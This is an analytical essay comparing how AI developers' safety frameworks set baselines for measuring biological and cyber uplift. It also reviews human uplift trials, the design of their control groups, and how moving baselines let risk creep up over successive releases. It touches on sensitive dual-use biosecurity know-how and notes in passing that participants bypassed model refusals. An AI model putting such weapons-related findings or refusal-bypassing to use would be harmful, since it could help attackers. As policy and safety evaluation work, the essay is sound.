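Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier document on April 7, 2026. A model is now rated High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that it could be a material factor in the outcome. Two models can both be material factors, so an equally capable rival no longer automatically keeps Meta's model from being rated High. Many American courts have treated the two fires similarly, asking whether each was a "substantial factor" in the damage, although Meta does not cite that test.

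Uniqueness is still part of the Critical tier. A model is Critical if continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. If a rival model were equally capable, Meta's model could still fall outside the deployment condition because it would not be unique. But it would remain at least High if it could substantially contribute to a scenario, and Meta would have to reduce the risk before releasing it.

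Meta relaxed the consequences at the same time. For Critical models, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and for High models, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change may be smaller than the change in labels, since the 2025 version also provided for safeguards that would bring a model down to the Moderate tier.

Meta's net-new criterion has changed more clearly and now covers outcomes that nobody can currently bring about with "existing tools and resources but without access to general-purpose AI". If novices can already make a weapon with a free chatbot, that outcome is still net new as long as they could not do it without such a chatbot. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, stays in the baseline because it is specialised. Meta sets no cut-off date, so new conventional resources also become part of the baseline.

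In cybersecurity, Meta replaced the black-market comparison with the cost and time feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". This is probably an improvement, because criminals use AI too. If AI makes their services cheaper, a new model compared against black-market prices will seem to save an attacker less money. But Meta's glossary defines Frontier AI as models that Meta itself is developing, so on a literal reading every rival's model could remain in the baseline. The net-new criterion suggests that Meta meant something broader.

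Meta did not change its definition of an uplift study, in which the control group may use existing AI models. It therefore excludes general-purpose AI when deciding which outcomes to cover, but can include it when measuring uplift. In the earlier example of an older and a newer model, including the older one in the baseline cut the uplift from 3 percentage points to half a point. Meta does not explain which figure determines whether the model is a material factor.

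Some of Meta's other rules make the choice less important. It has committed to publishing test results for comparable models, including other companies', alongside its own, so readers could see whether a small uplift came from a weak model or a well-equipped control group. Meta has also widened its definition of frontier AI. The 2025 glossary covered only models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones, although the introduction also included models that matched them. The new definition covers any model likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe.

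Meta's first cybersecurity tests do not use a baseline, so a rival's release does not affect the scores. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates it Moderate or lower. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated High until Meta has run harder tests, such as an attack on a corporate-scale network with standard defences.

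### Google DeepMind excludes generative AI

In 2025, Google DeepMind's biological threshold required an increase in an actor's capability but had no stated baseline for measuring it. As the Frontier Model Forum quoted it that May, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly assist a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols, resulting in a "substantial increase" in the actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

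Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, a model reaches the CBRN threshold if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". In a footnote, Google explains that "additional" means "relative to a baseline without generative AI". The footnote also applies to the thresholds for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and to a new, lower CBRN threshold for harm that is significant but not severe.

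Expected harm is the probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the harm it would then do. If a successful attack in the same example would kill 1,000 people, the new model adds 30 expected deaths per attempt under Google's baseline, or 5 if the baseline includes the older model.

A rival's release therefore cannot keep a Google model below the threshold. If one model crosses it, an equally capable successor should too, unless books, search engines or other conventional resources have greatly improved. Under Microsoft's baseline, the successor might not cross. Google considers other companies' public models only later, when it decides how much risk is acceptable after safeguards.

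Google's and Meta's baselines still differ on specialised AI, such as biology models that generate new protein sequences. Google's wording appears to exclude these models because they are generative, while Meta's baseline includes them because they are not general-purpose. The difference could matter for a trained biologist who already uses such software, but probably not for a novice.

Google's baseline is clearer than its measure of harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, points out that Google does not explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. Google still used both levels six months later when assessing a new model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

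### The Frontier Model Forum's consensus

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported an emerging consensus on biological weapons. Its six members' frameworks set slightly different versions of the same threshold. A model reaches it if, compared with other available resources, it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The members had not agreed on which resources to compare a model with. The Forum also called them "other baseline resources", a phrase broad enough to cover both the 2021 tools in OpenAI's baseline and the current open-weight models in Microsoft's.

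The Forum acknowledged this and called the choice of baseline an open question. It thought a baseline fixed to a particular year could prevent a "shifting goalpost", where each new model seems to add little because other tools are improving too, even as models' absolute capabilities become dangerous. But it worried that a fixed year might be too inflexible to stay useful long term.

The missing baseline also affects the evidence that the Forum recommends, such as whether a model is significantly better than the baseline resources at helping to acquire materials or troubleshooting a laboratory protocol. Without an agreed baseline, two evaluators could see the same answers from a model, and one could report a strong warning sign while the other reports none.

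The size of the increase is just as unsettled. Different members required "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum noted that developers had to judge for themselves what those words meant. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the updated frameworks of five developers, including Meta and Google DeepMind, still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

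A month after its report on biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum described the two approaches to the baseline in more detail. Under "static historical standards", a developer keeps its standard fixed at a point in time, such as 2023. Under "marginal risk assessments", the developer considers only what its model adds to what is already possible. These correspond to fixed and moving baselines, although a comparison with any baseline, even a fixed one from 2023, measures marginal risk.

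The Forum saw problems with both static and moving baselines. A static baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A moving baseline responds to such changes but allows "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up even though no single model crosses a threshold. An irresponsible company could also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

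Google's 2026 baseline and Meta's net-new criterion fit neither category. Both can grow, but new chatbots do not add to them. This prevents risk creep from one chatbot to the next, because each model is assessed on the whole difference between having such AI and not having it. The Forum's worry about careful developers falling behind remains, since a company may have to add safeguards to a model that is no more dangerous than one already on the market.

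A developer can respond to that worry by using different baselines at different stages. The Forum described Anthropic as doing this in 2025: it used the resources available in 2023 to assess a model before safeguards, but could consider competitors' models when deciding which safeguards to require. Google's current framework has a similar structure. Microsoft, by contrast, can count other models at the earlier stage, when it assesses how dangerous its own model is.

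The table compares the baseline wordings, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer and version | Quoted phrase | Date or tools named | Is other AI included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | "currently available open-weights models" | Tools and information available now | Open-weight models are; closed models are not mentioned |
| Amazon, in use by May 2025 | "existing tools, such as internet search" | Public research and tools, no date | Unclear |
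| Meta, February 2025 (superseded) | "existing tools and resources" | No date | Yes, as the Frontier Model Forum read it |
| Meta, April 2026 | "without access to general-purpose AI" | Existing tools, no date | Not when choosing outcomes; allowed in control groups |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "a baseline without generative AI" | No date | Generative AI is excluded |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | "tools available in 2021" | 2021 | Only AI from 2021 or earlier, read literally |
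| Anthropic, July 2026, known weapons | None | None | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026, novel weapons | "the best AI models as of 2023" | 2023, as an example | Only AI from 2023 or earlier |

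## What the comparison group may use in uplift studies

A developer can measure uplift by giving the model to some people but not others and comparing how well the two groups do at the same task. The control group, which doesn't get the model, stands in for a threat actor who has only the baseline. Researchers therefore have to turn a phrase such as "a baseline without generative AI" into rules about which websites people may open and which devices they may bring.

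What the control group may use varies a good deal between studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. Some limited their control groups to basic internet search, while others provided human experts or alternative software.

Researchers also choose the participants, the time limit and the method of scoring. Experts with a search engine may do so well that the model adds little, and novices with only two hours may fail whatever tools they have. Researchers cannot recruit real terrorists, so they use students or professionals, who usually lack a terrorist's motivation. If graders only read written plans, they will not see the mistakes people make in hands-on work.

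### GPT-4 and the internet

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early study of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, picked at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to answer five written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists from the company Gryphon Scientific marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

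On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The differences in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had measured nothing else. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also warned that ordinary significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

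The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The results therefore don't show that experts benefit more than students.

OpenAI described the baseline as existing resources, meaning the internet, but in practice it excluded AI. Although ChatGPT was an existing resource by then, members of the control group faced disqualification if they used any generative AI, including Google's AI search features. A proctor watched the experts' screens.

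The study tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web, so its results are now out of date. Later researchers kept much of its design.

### Anthropic's trial of weapons planning

In 2025 Anthropic ran a smaller trial that gave participants more time, and the results helped it decide how to protect Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people, recruited through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no human uplift trial for the other six companies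 it reviewed, including OpenAI, so it evidently did not count the 2024 study.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% (± 11 points) for people with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% (± 13 points) for people with Opus 4. Anthropic divided each model group's score by the control group's to get an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Both were below its threshold of 2.8 for ASL-3, the stricter level of safeguards, and every participant who used Opus 4 made at least one critical error. Anthropic still applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, and left Sonnet 4 at the lower level.

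Whether a model crosses the 2.8 threshold depends heavily on the control group's score. Against a control score of 25%, a model reaches the threshold at 70%. If the ± 13 points are a margin of error, Opus 4's true score could have been as high as 76%. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 plans would have crossed the threshold with an uplift of 2.86. With 8 to 10 people in a group, a difference of three points could easily be chance.

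Anthropic argued that it should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, "in this case, the internet". When it published this in September 2025, a free chatbot was arguably just as accessible. Anthropic's policy at the time, which measured uplift against the online resources of 2023, better justifies the control group. The control group still doesn't match it exactly, because participants could read web pages published after 2023 but couldn't use any of the chatbots already online that year.

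### Novices in a real laboratory

A plan that looks good on paper may still fail in the laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in a real laboratory and saw no uplift, but the tasks were basic and the internet-only participants did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot, which compared the internet alone with the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model. That pilot was also too small to give a statistically significant result.

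*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial, run at the research organisation Active Site with partial funding from the Frontier Model Forum. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 77 to work with AI models and 76 without. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructors and no written procedures. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

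The control group worked on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. They could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube, but firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging, so the baseline excluded human help as well as AI. This probably increased the measured uplift from the models, since a real novice without a chatbot might still ask a stranger on a forum.

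The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters, or with AI more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore looked for smaller signs of progress. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical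 model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated the improvement on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Mid-2025 models most likely helped novices modestly, although the results are also consistent with no help at all.

### A much larger effect on paper

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a far bigger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The team, mainly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ran its study entirely on computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from biology tests, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or engineering backgrounds typically did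 one longer task each, under one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it. Expert virologists, who could search the internet but not use AI, had averaged 0.222.

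One task, a long virology problem, was an exception. The researchers gave every participant the published paper on which the task depended, and the two groups scored about the same, 0.582 for the control group and 0.534 for the AI group. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. The result is shaky, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it fits a simple explanation of the other tasks, that the models helped by finding the right source for people who did not know where to look. OpenAI's baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would include such a paper, but not someone to direct participants to it.

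The two studies tested models from the same period on different kinds of work, so their results do not conflict. A model can answer a test question directly, but a person has to carry out the laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the computer study, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of them. More practised users might gain more than either study measured.

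### Keeping AI out of the control group

In the 2024 study, OpenAI could largely rely on instructions and a proctor to keep the control group from using AI. By mid-2025, AI summaries in search results had made this harder. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary, and Hong and colleagues blocked the summaries with firewalls. Neither method removes web pages that people wrote with a chatbot's help. A strict no-AI group would need an archive of old pages, which would also exclude everything useful that humans have written since.

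Participants in the control group may also cheat by using AI. One of the practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues contrasted uplift studies with drug trials, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional AI use, in no more than a quarter of sessions, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged every query on their own platform but could not rule out AI use elsewhere. They thought it unlikely because most of the people answering the written questions were hourly staff who gained nothing from a higher score.

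Hidden use of AI by the control group makes a model look safer than it is. If a quarter of the control group in the computer study had secretly used models as effectively as the group given AI, the control group's accuracy would have risen from 5% to 8%, and the measured advantage of having AI would have fallen from 3.4 times to about 2.1 times.

People in a control group also know they don't have AI, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. In the laboratory trial, the control group became more convinced over the eight weeks that AI would have helped them, while the people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping. If this discouraged the control group, AI would look more useful than it was, although both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration.

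The models can also change during a study. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the laboratory trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 in its final week, and the researchers gave both to the AI group. Because that group got the new models at the same time, the comparison between the groups remained fair, but it now measured the effect of access to the best models available that summer. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the computer study, where 11% of participants used it. Hidden changes are worse than announced ones. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model in a cybersecurity study had begun to refuse more requests although its name hadn't changed, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version.

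Those interviews took place in July and August 2025, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company. Two of the interviewers had also worked on the laboratory trial. The practitioners proposed remedies for most of these problems:

- Researchers can hand out locked-down laptops, block AI sites on the network, and keep the two groups apart by scheduling them at different times.
- They can monitor the control group's use of AI, and offer an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to it without losing pay.
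- They can choose incentives with care. A bonus for good work makes participants try as hard as a real attacker might, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.
- Developers can guarantee access to a fixed, labelled version of a model until the study ends.
- The field can agree on standard sets of tools for control groups, so that "internet only" means the same thing in every study.

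The last proposal would take little effort and help most, because it would let readers tell whether two results are comparable. None of these measures removes what participants have already learned from chatbots. About half of the students in OpenAI's 2024 study used language models every day.

### Three control groups and the questions they answer

Researchers might let the comparison group use AI because preventing it takes so much effort. Whether they should do so depends on the threshold the study is meant to inform.

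| What the control group may use | Question the study answers | Framework wording it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI | What does the model add to conventional resources? | Google DeepMind's baseline without generative AI; roughly, OpenAI's tools of 2021 |
| The internet and one earlier model | What does the new model add to that earlier one? | Anthropic's novel-weapons footnote, if the earlier model is among the best of 2023 |
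| Any tool they like | What does the new model add to what people use now? | Microsoft's currently available tools; Meta's definition of an uplift study |

A no-AI control group suits a threshold such as Google DeepMind's, which leaves generative AI out of the baseline. Critics sometimes object that such a group is unrealistic, and they are right that no attacker in 2026 would avoid chatbots, but this does not matter for a threshold defined that way.

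Giving the control group an earlier model is realistic only if attackers can use that model. A free open-weight model from last year would fairly represent part of Microsoft's baseline. The developer's own previous release may be a poor choice if it reliably refuses dangerous requests. Researchers usually remove the new model's safeguards before a trial, so they have to decide whether to remove the old model's too. If they leave the old model's safeguards in place, the measured difference will reflect both the new model's greater ability and its fewer refusals.

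Letting the comparison group choose its own tools comes closest to the real world, but the baseline then depends on the participants' habits. One person may use three paid chatbots and another none. Paskov and colleagues heard that someone who gains nothing from a model could succeed with it after six months of experience with AI. The same study could therefore produce a different result a year later, even if nobody had released a new model. Researchers would at least have to record what each person used.

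In Anthropic's 2025 figures, Opus 4's uplift would have been 1.5 instead of 2.53 if the control group had used Sonnet 4 and scored 42%, as people with that model did. The threshold of 2.8 would also have been impossible to reach, because it would have required a score of 118%. On any percentage scale, once the control group scores above about 36%, even a perfect score gives an uplift below 2.8. A developer that adds AI to the control group therefore has to reset its threshold as well.

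A better-equipped control group also makes uplift harder to detect. In the earlier example, an actor's chance of success was 2% with conventional tools, 4.5% with an older model and 5% with a new one. By the usual formula, a study needs about 590 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 5%, and about 28,000 to have the same chance of detecting the rise from 4.5% to 5%. The largest study mentioned in the interviews had nearly 5,000 participants, and the median was 110. A developer that gives its control group a recent model should therefore expect to find no statistically significant uplift, whether or not the new model is dangerous. The developer would have to report the range of effects the study cannot exclude.

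### What the 2026 system cards compare

System cards, the documents developers publish on a new model's abilities and safety, now rely heavily on comparisons with earlier models. An exception is the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic reports a trial with both kinds of control group. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons to write a laboratory protocol for a known virus in 16 hours. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the work.

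People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than the internet-only group. However, Anthropic had decided to treat the result as a warning sign only if the average fell below 1.8, regardless of how the other groups did. This fixed standard avoids the problem of a shifting comparison, but it measures how good the protocols are rather than how much the model improved them. Very capable biologists might meet it with little help.

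In the same document, Anthropic states that it measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, although its policy that month contained no baseline year. Neither of the trial's comparison groups matched that baseline, since one had no AI model and the other had a model from 2026.

The card also shows why comparing separate trials is risky. In an earlier, similar trial, participants using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at the task, but the groups were small, and the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

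A second trial had no control group. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to devise catastrophic scenarios, and graders judged the results consistent with those from previous models.

By September, the human tests that Anthropic described for Claude Mythos 5.1 no longer included an internet-only group. Biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic said it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. In February, it had given a related reason for not repeating the planning trial with Opus 4.6. It already required ASL-3 safeguards for any model at least as capable as Opus 4, and it reserved the expensive trials for weaker models whose status was in doubt.

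OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also gives comparison values for models OpenAI had already launched. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the model with its predecessors and with PhD-level experts. On three of four knowledge tests, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested, and on all four it beat every human expert. These tests show what the model knows when working alone, but they don't measure how much a novice gains from using it.

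Such comparisons are popular partly because they cost less than human trials. A developer can rerun a test on a new model, whereas a human trial needs new participants every time. However, old scores are not always usable. In an August update on GPT-5.6's content-safety tests, OpenAI cautioned that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable, because the graders, data and policies change.

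Comparing each new model with the last over many releases also invites risk creep, which one practitioner described to Paskov and colleagues as a "boiling frog" problem. Recording the results of a no-AI control group helps because researchers can return to them later. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents its laboratory trial as such a record, a snapshot of what novices could do in mid-2025 with and without AI. If a team repeats the tasks with a 2027 model, it can compare its participants with the 76 people who had only the internet, as well as with a new control group. The first comparison would include any change in the novices themselves, and the second would help show how large that change was.

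## How a moving baseline changes what counts as meaningful uplift

Few studies have tested the same model against more than one baseline, so the effect of changing the baseline is easiest to see with invented numbers.

### One model against four baselines

In a hypothetical example, a novice attempting a particular attack has a 1% chance of success without AI. The chance is 1.5% with the best models of 2023, 3% with a developer's previous model, which refuses most dangerous requests, and 6% with today's open-weight models. With the developer's new model, before any safeguards, the chance is 8%. The developer's threshold is an uplift of 3 percentage points.

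| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Uplift in percentage points | Ratio | Crosses the 3-point threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| Best models of 2023 | 1.5% | 6.5 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Safeguarded previous model | 3% | 5 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Today's open-weight models | 6% | 2 | 1.3 | No |

The model stays below the threshold only if the baseline includes today's open-weight models. A developer who uses that baseline could release the model without extra safeguards, even though a novice with it is eight times as likely to succeed as one without AI.

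The choice of baseline affects the decision only when the threshold lies between 2 and 7 points. The model would cross a 1-point threshold under all four baselines and a 10-point threshold under none. Measuring uplift as a ratio instead of in points changes which baselines put the model over the threshold. With a minimum ratio of 5, the example Vaccaro and colleagues gave, the model would cross the threshold when compared with no AI or with the models of 2023, but not when compared with its own predecessor.

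The figure for the predecessor also depends on how well its safeguards work. Suppose users find a reliable way around its refusals, and the novice's chance of success with the predecessor rises from 3% to 5.5%. The new model's uplift over it then falls from 5 points to 2.5, which is below the threshold, so the new model looks safer because the old model's safeguards failed.

Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, for many risks, it is unclear whether the baseline should be the level of risk with or without current AI systems. If the baseline includes them, it is also unclear whether a company should count its own systems or only its competitors'.

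### Ten small releases

Suppose the novice has a 1% chance of success without AI, and developers release ten models in a row, each of which raises that chance by another percentage point. A model crosses the threshold if its uplift is 2 points or more.

If the baseline includes every earlier model, each new model has an uplift of 1 point and none crosses the threshold, even though the novice's chance reaches 11% by the tenth release. With a fixed no-AI baseline, the second model raises the novice's chance to 3% and reaches the threshold, and every later model exceeds it.

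With the moving baseline, the result also depends on how often developers release models. If they had skipped every other release, each model would have added 2 points and crossed the threshold, even though the novice would still have ended up at 11%. Frequent small updates can therefore go without safeguards that the same progress in larger steps would have required.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. In the example above, the growth is linear because every model adds the same number of points. It becomes exponential if developers let each model increase the existing risk by the same proportion. If each release increased the risk by 20%, a 1% chance would grow to 6.2% after ten releases and 38%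 after twenty.

The moving baseline can hide growth in the novice's chance of success even if rivals never catch up. Suppose that chance rises by half a percentage point a month with the leading developer's best model, and rivals' models reach each level six months later.

| Month | Chance with the leader's model | Chance with rivals' models | Uplift over rivals | Uplift over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
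| 0 | 4% | 1% | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 10% | 7% | 3 | 9 |
| 24 | 16% | 13% | 3 | 15 |
| 36 | 22% | 19% | 3 | 21 |

In every row, the uplift over rivals is the monthly increase multiplied by the lag, or 0.5 × 6 = 3 points. It measures how far ahead the leader is. If rivals cut the lag to three months, this uplift would halve to 1.5 points while the novice's chance kept rising. Ratios can also fail to show growth. If the novice's chance doubled every year and rivals stayed six months behind, the leader's model would always be about 1.4 times as helpful as theirs.

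*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it caused progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The paper argues that the trend must come from a fixed period, such as 2018 to 2024. If developers kept updating the trend, a steady acceleration would raise it too, and progress might never exceed it by enough to cross the threshold.

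They applied the threshold to Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score rose about 44 points a year from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Mythos Preview in April 2026. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate of about 16 points a year, between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the model did not cross the threshold. Over the last step alone, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the rate was 54 points a year. That is 3.3 times the earlier rate but only about 1.5 times the rate between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so using the most recent step as the baseline removes more than half of the apparent acceleration.

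### Why small increases might add up to a large risk

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga (2025) make the general argument that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each model may appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Their example of a pre-AI baseline is 2023-level technology, so the term covers both a no-AI baseline and one fixed at 2023.

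This is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described, and Williams and colleagues share the concern. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries avoid the problem by judging systems against acceptability criteria set in advance and a stable baseline. AI developers have no such common baseline.

The argument depends on each new model making a successful attack more likely, which the ten-release example assumes. A new model might beat its predecessor on written questions and still not help a novice who keeps contaminating the cell cultures. If ten models in a row improve only on such questions, the danger hasn't grown, so a moving baseline hasn't hidden any increase.

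If the increases are real, the mistake is giving every model its own allowance. Koessler and colleagues explain that a threshold should be stricter when it covers fewer of the ways harm can occur, because it then covers only a fraction of the overall risk. US rocket launch regulators used to limit the risk from each of three dangers to 30 in a million: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total.

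The same arithmetic should apply to successive models. If society is willing to accept 2 extra points of risk in total, it can't let each of ten models add 2 points. It could limit each model to 0.2 points, but nobody knows in advance how many models there will be. It could also limit the total increase per year across all developers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, although someone developing a biological weapon may need several years. A yearly limit would stop developers from staying under the threshold by splitting their progress into smaller releases, but enforcing it would require someone to add up the effects of every developer's models.

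Marginal risk can also be misleading when several developers are dangerous at once. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant reasons that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each one's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. Another disagrees, with an example of three developers and a probability of 80% for each. If these are independent chances of causing a disaster, the total risk is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% without one of the developers. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, and the three marginal risks add up to less than 10 points.

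If the chance were 1% for each developer, the total would be just under 3% and each would account for about a third of it, as the first participant expected. Comparing a developer with what others are already doing therefore understates its contribution to the danger most when the danger is greatest.

### The case for a moving baseline

A developer can only choose between outcomes it can bring about. In the four-baseline example, a novice who can't get the new model will use an open-weight one and have a 6% chance of success. Withholding the new model prevents 2 successful attacks in every hundred attempts. It doesn't prevent 7, because open-weight models have already made the other 5 possible. Safeguards have drawbacks, such as blocking legitimate biologists' questions, and the developer should weigh those drawbacks against a reduction of 2 percentage points in the chance of success.

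This reasoning is more than an excuse for companies. A government trying to prevent attacks would also want to know that restricting the new model removes 2 points of risk, while 5 come from models already in circulation. It might then focus on screening synthetic DNA orders, which would also hinder people using the older models. Even the Berkeley recommendations, which oppose a moving baseline as a general policy, accept that comparing a new language model with other available ones could be valuable for assessing the marginal risk of releasing it.

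A fixed baseline also becomes less useful over time. Suppose three new models give a novice a 5%, 8% and 40% chance of success, and all three exceed a threshold set 3 percentage points above the novice's chance without AI. The developer then has to protect all three, even though the 5% model adds nothing for an attacker who can already download a better one, while the 40% model needs an urgent response. Eventually every competent model exceeds the threshold, so the developer can no longer use it to identify the models that add risk. Anthropic reached roughly this point when it decided not to repeat its planning trial with Opus 4.6.

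The Frontier Model Forum objected to fixed standards partly because the rest of the world changes too. Suppose someone posts a detailed laboratory manual online, and the novice's chance of success without AI rises from 1% to 4%. Measured against a baseline fixed before the manual appeared, the new model would still provide an uplift of 7 points, although the novice could now get 3 of them from the manual.

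An old baseline can also make a model look too safe. Suppose better DNA screening cuts the novice's chance without AI from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance with the new model from 8% to 3.5%. The model's uplift is 3 points over the current baseline, which reaches the threshold, but only 2.5 points over the old one. In both cases, the error comes from using an outdated baseline, not from excluding AI. A no-AI baseline avoids this error if it is updated for new manuals and new defences, as Google DeepMind's wording allows.

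Developers can also fix the loss of information without moving the baseline. They can set several thresholds, for example at uplifts of 3, 10 and 30 points, so that the 5% and 8% models cross only the lowest and the 40% model crosses all three. Or they can publish the uplift itself instead of only whether a model crossed a threshold.

The point about what withholding would change is harder to answer because it is correct for a single release. But a frontier safety framework applies to many releases. In the ten-release example, withholding any one model would prevent only a 1-point increase in the novice's chance, but the ten releases together raise it by 10 points. If every developer had used the fixed baseline and the safeguards had worked, developers would have started protecting their models at the second release, and the novice's chance would have stayed near 2%.

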